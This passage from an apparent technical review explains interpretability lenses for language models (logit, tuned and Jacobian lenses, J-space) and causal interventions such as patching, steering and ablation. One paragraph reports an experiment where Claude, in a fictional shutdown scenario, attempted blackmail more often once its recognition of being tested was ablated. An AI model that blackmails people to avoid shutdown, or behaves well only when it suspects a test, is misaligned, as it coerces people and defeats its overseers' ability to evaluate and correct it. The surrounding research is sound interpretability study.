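where $p_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the model's own prediction and $p_{\mathrm{lens}}$ is the lens's. The network and its unembedding stay fixed. Because the target is the model's prediction rather than the true next word, the lens gains nothing by learning facts about language that the model lacks. This removes one worry about probes, which can solve a labelled task by themselves.

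In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted text better than the logit lens and with much less bias. A map trained at one layer of Pythia 12B usually also worked at neighbouring layers, with a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger between layers whose activations had less similar covariances (the rank correlation between similarity and loss was −0.78). Nearby layers of this model thus use nearly the same code, while layers further apart share less of it. Belrose and colleagues also found that maps trained on LLaMA 13B worked well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it.

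The tuned lens's objective, though, rewards predicting the output rather than describing the current state. In the champagne example, a middle state may contain "France" when "Paris" is already the likely output, and the tuned lens gets a lower loss for "Paris".

### The Jacobian lens and J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced the J-lens, which is based on how small changes to an intermediate state affect the final state. If we add a small vector $\delta$ to the state at layer $l$ and position $t$, the final state at position $t'$ changes by approximately $K\delta$, where $K = \partial h_{L,t'} / \partial h_{l,t}$ is the Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the $i$-th number of the final state changes with the $j$-th number of the intermediate state.

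The Jacobian for one prompt mixes a general effect with a local one. In a question about capitals, strengthening "France" might raise "Paris", and in a question about languages it might raise "French". If it also makes the model somewhat more likely to say "France" in a wide range of texts, averaging will bring that common effect out. The J-lens therefore uses

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \mathrm{prompt}} \left[ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}} \right]$$

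with an average over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each. The result is one matrix per layer, which the lens then applies to the whole state rather than to a small change. Fewer texts also suffice. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues, ten were enough for the J-lens to outperform the other two lenses.

The average includes later positions as well as the current one. Nanda explains why this helps with the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", but the next word is "plays", so a lens aimed at the next token is unlikely to rank "basketball" highly there. The J-lens also counts the effect on the word after "of". Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage to including later positions, because versions restricted to the current position did only mildly better than the logit lens in tests.

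Row $i$ of $W_U J_l$ is the J-lens vector $v_i$ for token $i$. Apart from normalisation, the token's score is $v_i \cdot h_l$. The J-lens thus provides, without labelled examples, a linear reader for every token at every layer, like the direction $w$ for "France".

These vectors also define the J-space. There are more tokens than numbers in the stream, so the J-lens vectors can typically produce any state as a weighted sum, usually in many different ways. To say that a state is a combination of J-lens vectors therefore rules out nothing. The J-space contains only sums of at most $k$ vectors with weights that are never negative:

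$$\mathcal{J}_k = \Big\{ \sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_i \ge 0 \Big\}$$

Gurnee and colleagues usually choose a $k$ of 25 or less, because they found that about that many vectors are meaningfully active at a time. They concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

With two dimensions, three tokens whose vectors are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and $k = 1$, the J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The state $(3, 0.5)$ lies on none of them. Its J-space component is the nearest point on any ray, $(3, 0)$, and the remainder is $(0, 0.5)$. The J-space is not a flat subspace, because the sum of two of its points can lie outside it. For example, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$ both lie on rays, but their sum, $(1, 2)$, does not. In Claude, the J-space component never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance of the states.

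Finding the component also gives a different list of concepts than ranking the scores does. A ranking can fill up with near-synonyms, because tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar vectors. Adding a vector to a sparse sum helps little if the sum already includes a similar one.

### Why a trained lens can skip to the answer

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered a question by identifying Mars and recalling its colour, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars" and then "red" in successive layers. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent depth onwards, and "Mars" appeared only lower in its list, in some layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tuned lens as skipping ahead to the output.

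A small model shows how it can happen. Let $x$ be the strength of "France" in a middle state. The later layers pass it on, so the final score for "France" is $x$. They also look up the capital, so the final score for "Paris" is 3 if $x$ exceeds 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose $x$ is always 0 or 1. At $x = 1$, the model outputs "Paris", which scores 3, while "France" scores 1.

An affine fit (a straight line with a constant) has only two points to match, and for "Paris" the line $3x$ passes through both. At $x = 1$ the fit gives 3 for "Paris" and 1 for "France", so it reads "Paris" in a state that contains only "France". The J-lens uses the average derivative instead. Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.99 lowers the "France" score by 0.01 and leaves the "Paris" score at 3, and a small change near $x = 0$ also affects only "France". The average derivative is therefore 1 for "France" and 0 for "Paris", so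 at $x = 1$ the J-lens gives 1 for "France" and 0 for "Paris" and reads "France".

Nanda explains the difference in much the same way. Regression estimates what the final state usually contains when the model is at a given middle state, so it includes everything that later computation tends to derive from that state. A derivative measures what happens if the content becomes very slightly stronger. Such a small change rarely triggers a new nonlinear step, so the output mostly shows the content itself. Nanda describes the tuned lens as a regression between states, whereas Belrose and colleagues trained it to match output probabilities. The example comes out the same either way, because only a map that puts "Paris" 2 points ahead at $x = 1$ reproduces the model's probabilities.

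However, the explanation depends on where the states lie. If $x$ instead follows a Gaussian distribution with a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, many states are close to the threshold. A sudden step has no derivative, so we replace it with a steep ramp on which the "Paris" score climbs from 0 to 3 while $x$ increases by 0.01. The slope on the ramp is 300, and about 0.8 percent of the states lie there, so the average derivative is about 2.4. The J-lens now reads "Paris" too. The table gives the scores of both methods at $x = 1$.

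| Values of $x$ | Affine fit, "France" | Affine fit, "Paris" | Averaged derivative, "France" | Averaged derivative, "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 or 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Gaussian | 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 2.4 |

In the Gaussian case the fitted line for "Paris" also has a slope of 2.4, and its score is higher only because it includes a constant of 0.3. The match between the slopes is exact. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the averaged derivative equals the least-squares slope whenever the states are Gaussian. For a single number $x$ with density $p$, mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the argument takes one line:

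$$\mathbb{E}[f'(x)] = \int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx = -\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx = \frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)(x-\mu)]}{\sigma^2} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(f(x), x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)}$$

The second step is integration by parts, which requires $f(x)p(x)$ to vanish far from the mean. The third uses a property of the Gaussian density, $p'(x) = -(x-\mu)\,p(x)/\sigma^2$. The last expression is the slope of the least-squares line. The same holds for whole vectors, with matrices of covariances in place of single numbers:

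$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

Here $f(h)$ is the average of the final states at the current and later positions. On this account, the J-lens approximates the best linear prediction of what the model will represent at its last layer from the current position onward. If the states are not Gaussian, the two sides can differ, and Yan and colleagues derive a formula for the difference. The two sides are also equal when the later layers are linear, as in the swap example, whatever the distribution of the states.

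In Qwen3-8B they estimated two errors, one from replacing nonlinear layers with a linear map and one from the departure from a Gaussian. Both errors shrank towards the output, which they suggest is why the J-lens reads poorly in early layers.

If real states were Gaussian, the J-lens would give the same readout as a regression trained to predict the same future states, so it would have no general protection against skipping ahead. The tuned lens, however, is trained to predict only the next token. Comparing the two lenses therefore varies both the method and the target, and the tuned lens's tendency to report the next token may come partly from its target.

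### What survives the averaging

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, reject the Gaussian premise because a few numbers in a transformer's state are often orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which would be extremely unlikely under a Gaussian distribution. Dehaene and colleagues note that the Claude study also found strongly non-Gaussian activity in the J-space, with pronounced spikes. Ostrow and colleagues also show that in four open models the averaged Jacobian had quite different characteristic strengths from the individual Jacobians. Since an average of local descriptions may not describe any one place well, they ask what the averaged Jacobian retains.

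Averaging across contexts cancels effects with opposite signs. Suppose that strengthening a direction for negation moves the final state by $+2$ in one context and by $-2$ in another, while strengthening "France" moves it by $+1$ in both. The average effect is 0 for negation and 1 for "France". The J-lens therefore picks out "France", although the effect of negation is twice as large in each context.

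To make this precise, Ostrow and colleagues split the strength of any direction $v$ in the averaged Jacobian into three factors:

$$\|J_l v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The magnitude $a(v)$ is the average size of the effect, which is larger if the layers amplify the change or if it lasts over many positions. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how similar the effect is at successive later positions. The topic of a document may have a steady effect, whereas the effect of a word's grammatical type may change from one word to the next and cancel out. The context coherence $\rho_c$, also between 0 and 1, measures how well the effect agrees between contexts. In the example, negation has a magnitude of 2 and a context coherence of 0, while "France" has a magnitude of 1 and a context coherence of 1.

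None of these factors depends on how much the states vary along $v$, so a direction can be strong in the J-lens and still account for very little of the variance. This fits the finding that the J-space accounted for only a small share of the variance in Claude.

They tested the theory on small two-layer transformers. The training sequences came from a generator with three hidden variables, each moving around a ring of two or eight positions, and some tokens revealed the variables' positions. They varied magnitude by changing how long a variable kept its course before jumping to a random position, lag coherence by changing the speed of rotation, and context coherence by using a separate signal that sometimes reversed a token's meaning. In each case the strongest J-lens directions matched the hidden variables in the predicted order, except in one training run at the second layer. The test of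 context coherence was noisier. The variable whose meaning the signal scrambled completely should have had a coherence near 0, but its value in the transformers was much higher.

Ostrow and colleagues studied only toy models, so their account of Claude is an extrapolation. It is mathematically compatible with Yan and colleagues' account. The three-factor formula holds for any distribution of states, and the least-squares result includes a correction for non-Gaussian distributions. The two groups disagree about whether the Gaussian case is a useful guide to real language models.

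If the same J-lens vector picks up "France" in several contexts, that is some evidence of context consistency. But the J-lens averages over contexts, which favours consistent vectors. A code for "France" that the model uses only in questions about wine would contribute little to the average, and the J-lens would probably miss it. We therefore can't use the proportion of consistent contents among J-lens readings to estimate their proportion in the layer.

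Changing how the lens averages effects across positions changes what it is sensitive to. Ostrow and colleagues multiply the effects at successive positions by weights that rotate at a chosen rate, so that effects rotating at the same rate add up instead of cancelling. In one training run of their toy model, this picked out the faster-moving hidden variables. They suggest it could isolate quickly changing information such as syntax.

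Yan and colleagues found that a minority of position pairs dominates the average. Some of these pairs link a position with itself or a close neighbour, which makes the J-lens partly a short-range predictor. The others involve a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. They report that the lens found correct intermediate concepts more often when they averaged over only the 10 to 20 percent of positions with the strongest effects. They also tried to separate the short-range part from the part due to special positions, but the two abilities increased and decreased together.

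### Tests with known intermediate steps

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected prompts with a known intermediate step. The step was always a single token that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, like "France" in the champagne prompt. The six kinds of prompt were multi-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and typing errors. A lens recovered a step at rank $k$ if the token was among its top $k$ at any layer. They combined the results over many values of $k$ into a score that reaches 1 if the lens recovers every step at rank 1.

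The J-lens had the highest score on all six kinds. It beat the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and associations and substantially on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing for associations and poetry. For both, the state was read at a position where the next token was only a full stop or a line break, which put the tuned lens at a particular disadvantage because it is trained to predict the next token.

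The ranking changes when the lenses are judged on how well they predict the model's output. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training, and the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this in the J-lens's favour because they want to see the steps before the answer. Interventions along the lenses' directions supported their view, since the effects were larger for the J-lens. An auditor who wants to know how early a model has settled on its answer would have reason to prefer the tuned lens.

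Comparing the lenses shows that one can predict the output better than another without reading more from the state. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the top tokens of the three lenses almost never agreed. The tuned lens's trained matrix was close to the identity there, and the lens outperformed the logit lens because of the constant vector $b_l$, which is the same for every input. A probe can gain accuracy in a similar way by favouring the most common label. In later layers, the J-lens and the logit lens came to agree, while the tuned lens continued to predict the model's output. All three converged in the last few layers, because little computation remained to correct for.

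The evidence from outside Anthropic is mixed. Nanda and two collaborators tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, using a J-lens they built from 25 texts and new test questions they wrote to suit the weaker model. They reproduced the results for multilingual questions and typing errors. Scores for associations looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because the dataset accepted only one answer and related words ranked far above others. The results for poetry and arithmetic did not replicate, and he thinks experimenter error or the model's lesser abilities are plausible reasons.

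### Missed concepts and false readings

The most obvious limit of the lenses is their vocabulary. A concept has a J-lens vector only if it has its own token. The model may represent "prompt injection" as one concept, but the J-lens can show it only as "prompt" and "injection", which the reader has to combine. The J-lens showed "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot".

A vocabulary may also happen to include a token for a concept that the J-lens would otherwise miss. Qwen's vocabulary has single tokens for whole Chinese phrases, including some that mean "what does this mean". Nanda and his collaborators found those tokens in the J-lens readings for ambiguous text, such as crossword clues and lines of verse. He suspects that models with mostly English vocabularies represent similar concepts that the J-lens cannot show because the vocabulary has no single token for them.

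Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around the limit with a "template lens". They had Claude write short passages that lead up to a given word and stop just before it, for about 12,700 common words. The vector for a word $w$ is

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} (\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu_w$ is the average state at the end of the passages for $w$, $\mu$ is the average over all words, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the states and $\lambda$ is a small constant that stabilises the calculation. The formula comes from the regression side of the identity for Gaussian states, with the probability of saying $w$ as the function $f$. On multi-step questions whose hidden step was one to four tokens long, the template lens did about equally well at every length, whereas the J-lens got sharply worse as the length increased.

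The template lens and the J-lens did about equally well on single-token steps, so regression can closely approximate the averaged derivative on real states. But the template lens sometimes skipped to the answer in early layers, as the tuned lens does. This could be because the Gaussian identity holds only roughly, but it may also be because the template lens, unlike the J-lens, focuses on the next word.

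For longer phrases, Gurnee and colleagues trained a language model to propose descriptions of a state and used a second, fixed model to turn those descriptions into vectors. In a conversation about a painkiller overdose, this "oracle lens" produced a phrase about the toxic dosage. The method requires two additional trained models, and training one of them to propose phrases brings back some of the risk that the describing model adds content of its own.

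Even a correct list of words doesn't show how they are related. If a lens returns "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell from the list whether the model has linked the number to the legs or merely has all three concepts active.

In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, the J-lens readings are mostly noise. These layers may hold no content that the model could put into words, or they may hold it in a form that the lens fails to read. Gurnee and colleagues do not know which. The error estimates of Yan and colleagues make the second explanation plausible but don't exclude the first. In either case, early layers do hold some information, since probes could read most parts of speech from BERT's initial word vectors.

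Some later readings are also hard to interpret, and Gurnee and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. The top tokens might be noise from the averaging, parts of a concept that lacks its own token, or real content that the reader fails to recognise. Nanda expects many false positives and would use the J-lens to suggest hypotheses rather than confirm them. He says false positives could arise if the vectors for English words are longer than those for other languages, because the English scores would then vary more and more of them would reach the top of the list by chance. In that case, seeing English words while a model processes another language would be weaker evidence that it works in English.

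Some content in the middle layers may not correspond to any word. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) built a transformer from units with values between 0 and 1, which act as detectors for conditions such as "A and B are both present". The plain unembedding could not decode what these units wrote in the middle layers, because the state there was rotated relative to the output. A tuned lens for each layer corrected the rotation and made the computation behind a prediction visible several layers earlier. Most units detected something specific, but only about half wrote something that matched a category of words. The units without a matching category tended to carry abstract concepts, which became readable as tokens only in the final layers. A lens's failure to show such a concept in a middle layer is therefore not evidence that the concept is absent.

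## From readable to used: intervening on what was read

Probes and lenses work on a copy of a network's state and don't change the network. Later layers may not use what they read, even when a probe or lens reads "France" clearly. Barez and colleagues report that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in networks, but they caution that researchers still have to consider what they can conclude from its presence. To show that later layers use a piece of information, an experimenter has to intervene on it and compare the result with an undisturbed run.

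### Patching, steering and ablation

Patching replaces part of a state with its value from another run or another concept. For the champagne prompt, the experimenter could run the model on a second prompt about the country that makes sake, store the state at one layer and position, and write it over the corresponding state of the champagne run. This copies everything the stored state holds. A narrower patch copies only the amount along one direction $u$ of length 1:

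$$h' = h + (u \cdot h_{\mathrm{donor}} - u \cdot h)\,u$$

Steering adds a direction $v$ to the activation $h$ at a strength the experimenter chooses, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and needs no second run. Ablation removes part of the computation, such as the whole component of $h$ along a unit vector $u$, $h' = h - (u \cdot h)\,u$, or the output of an attention head.

The study of Claude models, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, relies mostly on a patch that exchanges two concepts. It uses their J-lens vectors, the directions that on average make the model more likely to say each word. (*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, a 2026 paper, tests whether such vectors can steer a second model after a rotation.) With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix $V$, the patch is

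$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c)$$

where the pseudoinverse $V^{\dagger}$ finds how much of each vector the state contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. Let the vector for "France" be $(1, 0, 0)$, the vector for "Japan" $(1, 1, 0)$ and the state $(3, 1, 5)$. The state contains 2 of "France" and 1 of "Japan", plus the 5 in the third coordinate. After the swap it contains 1 of "France" and 2 of "Japan", which gives $(3, 2, 5)$. The third coordinate keeps its value, as does everything else outside the plane of the two vectors.

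Suppose such a swap changes the model's answer from "Paris" to "Tokyo". The usual argument is that later layers use the country, because the edit changed only the country and the answer changed to match the new one. Both premises need checking, and so does the inference from them.

An edit may change more than the country. Copying the whole state from the sake prompt also copies information about the drink, and possibly the already computed answer "Tokyo". Editing a single direction changes less, but that direction may still mix the country with something correlated with it, as in the probe that distinguished France from Japan by separating food from electronics.

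The change in the output also has to be specific. Almost any large disturbance can stop a model from answering "Paris", but a random one will rarely make it answer "Tokyo", which is one token among tens of thousands. A successful swap is therefore stronger evidence than an ablation, where the prediction is usually only that the model will do worse.

Even if both premises hold, the edited state may be unlike any state the network produces by itself. The experiment then shows what later layers can do with an artificial state, which may differ from what they ordinarily do. An edit that has no effect is also hard to interpret, because the model may be using another copy of the content, as Gemma-3-4B-it did with "Texas" in the questions about capitals.

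### Grammar in BERT and the board in Othello-GPT

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) used ablation to test whether BERT uses the kind of content that probes had found in it. The method erases a property, such as part of speech, from the model's states, passes the result to the layer that predicts words, and measures how much the predictions change. To erase a property that linear probes can read, one can train a probe, remove the component of the states along its weights, and repeat with a new probe until none beats guessing. The study found that probes can decode a property accurately even when the model doesn't use it to predict words. It also looked at what BERT uses at each layer to re-examine the layer order that Tenney and colleagues had reported.

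Erasure may remove too much, because the erased directions can also carry other information, such as which word is at that position. A fair test would therefore compare its effect with that of removing the same number of random directions. Erasure may also remove too little, because a later layer may still be able to use a property nonlinearly when no linear probe can read it.

A network that plays the board game Othello uses the board position that probes can decode from its states. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learns from lists of moves to continue a game with legal ones. It is never given the rules or a picture of the board, but probes could still recover the position from its states. Editing the states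 to match a different position changed the predicted moves accordingly.

This is a demanding test because each board position has its own set of legal moves, and editing the board leaves the list of moves in the input unchanged. If the network had only learned which moves tend to follow one another, we would have no reason to expect it to produce the moves that are legal on the edited board.

The original study found that nonlinear probes recovered the board better than linear ones, which suggested a nonlinear representation. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) traced the difference to the labels. The earlier probes were trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. If $m$ is $+1$ for that player's discs and $-1$ for the opponent's, and $s$ is $+1$ when Black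 is about to move and $-1$ when White is, then a disc is black exactly when $m \times s = +1$. A linear probe can read $m$ if the network stores it along a direction, but it cannot multiply $m$ by $s$, just as it could not multiply the two signs in the imagined network with two countries. Linear probes worked with the new labels, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to control the predicted moves.

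Later work has mostly strengthened this result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) read all 64 squares from a state of 512 numbers with a single linear map and applied the edit at just one layer. The probe worked even on a one-layer version of the network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises several studies as showing a two-step procedure, in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that the models learned similar features of the board.

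The 2023 study of linear representations also found hints that the network may use several circuits to predict legal moves near the end of a game. A successful edit in one phase of the game therefore does not guarantee that the network uses its representation of the board in the same way throughout. Othello is also a favourable case because the legal moves depend only on the position, whereas the next word of a text rarely depends so completely on one hidden variable.

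### Passing on an answer or working it out

An edit can change the answer as predicted even if later layers do no reasoning with the edited content. If a patch from the sake prompt already carries "Tokyo", later layers need only pass it on, and the output is the same as if the patch had carried "Japan" and later layers had looked up the capital. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, call the first case "relay" and the second, in which later layers combine the patched content with other knowledge, "recombination".

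They distinguish the two accounts by choosing a donor for which the accounts predict different answers. For the champagne prompt, the donor could be a prompt about the main language of the country that makes sake. The output stays "Paris" if later layers don't use the patch. It becomes "Japanese" if they pass on the donor's answer, and "Tokyo" if they combine the donor's country with the original question about a capital.

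He and Wu built a language model with 6.9 million parameters to test this design. One module reads who holds each object, another reads where each person is, and modules can exchange information only through a shared channel. In one example, the original text puts Jeff in the room, holding a football, and Bill in the hospital. The donor text gives the football to Bill instead and places him in the kitchen. The experimenters ask where the football is and patch in the donor's message. The answer "room" would mean that the receiving module ignores the message, and "kitchen" would mean that it relays the donor's answer. "Hospital" would mean that it takes the name Bill from the message and looks up Bill's location in its own memory.

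Four models trained in this way gave the recombined answer in 97 percent of cases with the patch, compared with 0.4 percent without it. The message worked by changing what the receiving module looked up. When He and Wu kept the patch but restored the module's original memory queries, the original output returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They also checked the method on networks built to relay or to recombine, and it identified the right computation in all 4,096 cases.

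Two further models differed only in their training data, yet one relayed and the other recombined. Both had the same accuracy and responded in the same way to cutting the channel and to an ordinary patch, so none of these measures could reveal the difference. He and Wu's own model suits the test because the channel is the only route between modules, whereas information in an ordinary transformer can take many routes. They report that the test also worked at a known interface inside Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a pretrained transformer.

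### Naming an item Claude has thought of

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it in one word. In one run, "Soccer" appeared in the J-lens just before the model named it. Swapping the J-lens vectors for "Soccer" and "Rugby" at every position made the model answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, they swapped in items that had not been among the model's ten most likely answers, and this moved those items into the top five in 88 percent of trials.

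This result is unsurprising by itself, because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on output words. Gurnee and colleagues therefore tested whether these directions have a special role or whether any direction that encodes the concept would work as well. They built a vector for each concept without the J-lens, by recording the state just before Claude replied to "Tell me about" the concept and subtracting the average state for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which is a sum of 16 J-lens vectors with non-negative weights, and the remainder.

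The J-space part carried only 6 to 7 percent of a vector's variance, but swapping it brought the new item into the top five in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent for swapping the remainder.

Gurnee and colleagues rescaled all these edits to the same size. Since variance is proportional to squared length, the remainder of a typical concept vector is nearly four times as long as its J-space part, and rescaling removes this advantage. The comparison therefore shows that J-space directions are much more effective for their length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes at its original length.

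The remainder's small effect might also be indirect, if later layers use the remainder to write the concept back into the J-space. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues repeated the swaps while clamping the relevant J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the undisturbed run at every position and layer. The remainder's effect fell to zero. For naming, however, this may be weaker evidence of an indirect effect than it seems. The J-lens and the logit lens converge in the last layers, so holding the coordinate for "Rugby" fixed there nearly fixes the model's output score for "Rugby". An edit to the remainder could then hardly change the answer, whether its effect was direct or indirect.

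Another experiment shows that J-lens vectors can do more than make the model output a word next. Gurnee and colleagues told the model that a thought might have been implanted in its activations and asked it to report what it detected. Adding a concept's J-lens vector to the states of the user's message made the model report that concept in most trials. With the vector for "lightning", the model said "lightning" only when it named the thought, not earlier in its reply. Adding the remainder of a concept vector rarely produced a report, even at several times the strength.

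### Swapping the middle step

Editing an intermediate step is a harder test because the edited concept and the expected answer are different words. Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Swapping the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed its answer to "6". On 50 two-step questions like this one, swapping the intermediate concept with a randomly chosen replacement of the same kind made the answer matching the replacement the model's top choice in 54 percent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 percent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

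The vector for "ant" might overlap with the vector for "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two edits took effect. If swapping the animals worked only because of this overlap, both edits should start to work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping intermediate concepts took effect earlier than swapping answers, by a median of about 17 percentage points of depth. This fits the model identifying the animal first and the number of legs later.

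They also repeated the split into two parts. To get a vector for each intermediate concept, they averaged the states from prompts that imply it in different ways and subtracted the average over all the concepts. The J-space part typically explained 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. Swapping this part changed the answer as intended on 61 percent of 90 prompts, about as often as swapping the plain J-lens vectors (60 percent). Swapping the remainder succeeded on 28 percent, or 6 percent when they clamped the intermediate concept's J-space coordinates.

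This clamp is more informative than the one for naming, because it can hold "China" fixed while "Beijing" is free to change. But it covered every token in the J-space part of the concept's vector, and a vector for China may well include words related to its capital. If so, some of the drop could again come from clamping the answer itself.

The correct result of a single edit can also depend on the question. After a swap of "France" and "China", Claude gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on what the prompt asked for. Relay alone would have trouble explaining this, since one finished answer would not fit all the questions. Across sixteen kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap.

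Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-lens. This is plausible given the swap formula, because exchanging two amounts near zero changes almost nothing. Swaps of countries worked most reliably, while swaps of number words worked poorly. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that the J-lens vectors for number words don't capture.

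Some of the edited contents were plans. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude had "fight" in its J-lens as the rhyme for the next line before writing that line, and continued with "the coming fight". When "fight" was swapped for "light", it wrote "the morning light". The edit also changed the word before the rhyme, from "coming" to "morning", as one would expect if the model chooses its words to lead up to a planned ending. In another test, Claude had to repeat or switch its previous choice between A and B, depending on whether the last outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping "repeat" and "switch" in the J-space reversed its choice in both directions.

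### Tasks that do not depend on the J-space

The same content can matter for one task and not for another. In the experiment with Spanish passages, the J-lens showed "Spanish" at similar rates in four kinds of task. Swapping it for "French" changed the language Claude reported and also answers that depended on the language, such as the pre-euro currency, which became the franc instead of the peseta. But Claude still continued the text in Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the passage. Since Claude could not write fluent Spanish without some information about the language, those tasks presumably rely on another representation of it.

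In a related test, Claude had to continue a text whose lines were all roughly the same length. It broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Numbers did appear when Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude for the length of a line. When they swapped counts in the forties for counts in the sixties, one answer changed from 46 to 65, but the same swap had no effect on where Claude broke its lines.

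To test the J-space as a whole, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every position across a band of layers. They kept any vector whose token was among the ten most likely outputs of the unmodified run, so that the ablation would not simply delete the answer. They ran the ablation at three strengths, from light to heavy, by varying the range of layers.

Under heavy ablation, Sonnet 4.5 kept nearly all its accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding the odd one out, extracting answers from a text, classifying sentiment and judging grammaticality. Accuracy on two-step questions fell to near zero. Scores on open trivia questions, analogies, summaries, translation, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher fell well below those of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems held up much better when the model could write out its steps,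 which Gurnee and colleagues attribute to the written text taking over the role of the J-space.

They describe the tasks that survive the ablation as automatic, and suggest that independence from the J-space could serve as a definition of automatic processing in a language model. Automatic tasks would then survive the ablation by definition. The finding is informative only for tasks we can classify as automatic or flexible beforehand, and the classification isn't always obvious. For example, multiple-choice and open questions both draw on stored knowledge, but only the multiple-choice questions survived.

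Ablations become harder to interpret when the model writes a long text afterwards. In a fictional scenario, Claude learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Claude then said it was being tested in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. They conclude that recognising the test had helped prevent blackmail.

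Responding in the collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda proposes a simpler explanation for part of the effect. The ablation may only stop the model from writing words like "fake", which would otherwise influence what it does next. He still expects some real effect, because undisturbed runs that never mentioned a test contained no blackmail either.

### The replication on Qwen

Nanda and his collaborators repeated several of the interventions on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swapping named items had a weak positive effect, and the results for multilingual questions replicated for both readings and interventions. On two-step questions, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate concept for some prompts, and better over the whole set. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Even if so, the results don't rule out that the edits worked through an overlap between the vectors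 for concepts such as "France" and "Paris", which makes them weaker evidence for a separate middle step than the results for Claude.

Errors in the J-lens also matter more for interventions than for reading. If a lens vector is only roughly aligned with a concept, ablation removes only part of the concept. Nanda notes that negative steering can compensate, but it also adds more of whatever else the vector contains.

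Nanda's team experimented with the Chinese tokens that mean "what does this mean". Ablating them had little effect, but strong negative steering made Qwen less likely to recognise puns and other wordplay. For example, it took "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat" as a remark about nutrition. The team used the strongest steering at which the text stayed coherent. Nanda considers the result decent evidence that the tokens matter, but concedes that it is always difficult to rule out that steering is simply breaking the model.

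In the forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a self-described beginner found that the J-lens predicted the next token worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did worse on tokens up to five places ahead. The post tested only readings, so it doesn't show whether swaps work. In a forum comment, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors for Llama-70B into a J-space part and a remainder. The model denied noticing the remainder when it was present, but Viswanath reports that the remainder still had a causal effect. That would fit the results on Spanish, in which content that the model doesn't report still guides its behaviour.

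### A patch can wake a dormant direction

A patch can change a model's output as predicted even if it acts through a direction that never encoded the concept. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2023) describes how this happens. Suppose a model's state is $(1, 0)$ for France and $(-1, 0)$ for Japan, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The country changes only the first coordinate, so it has no effect on the output in ordinary runs. The second coordinate is always 0 in those runs, but changing it could change the output.

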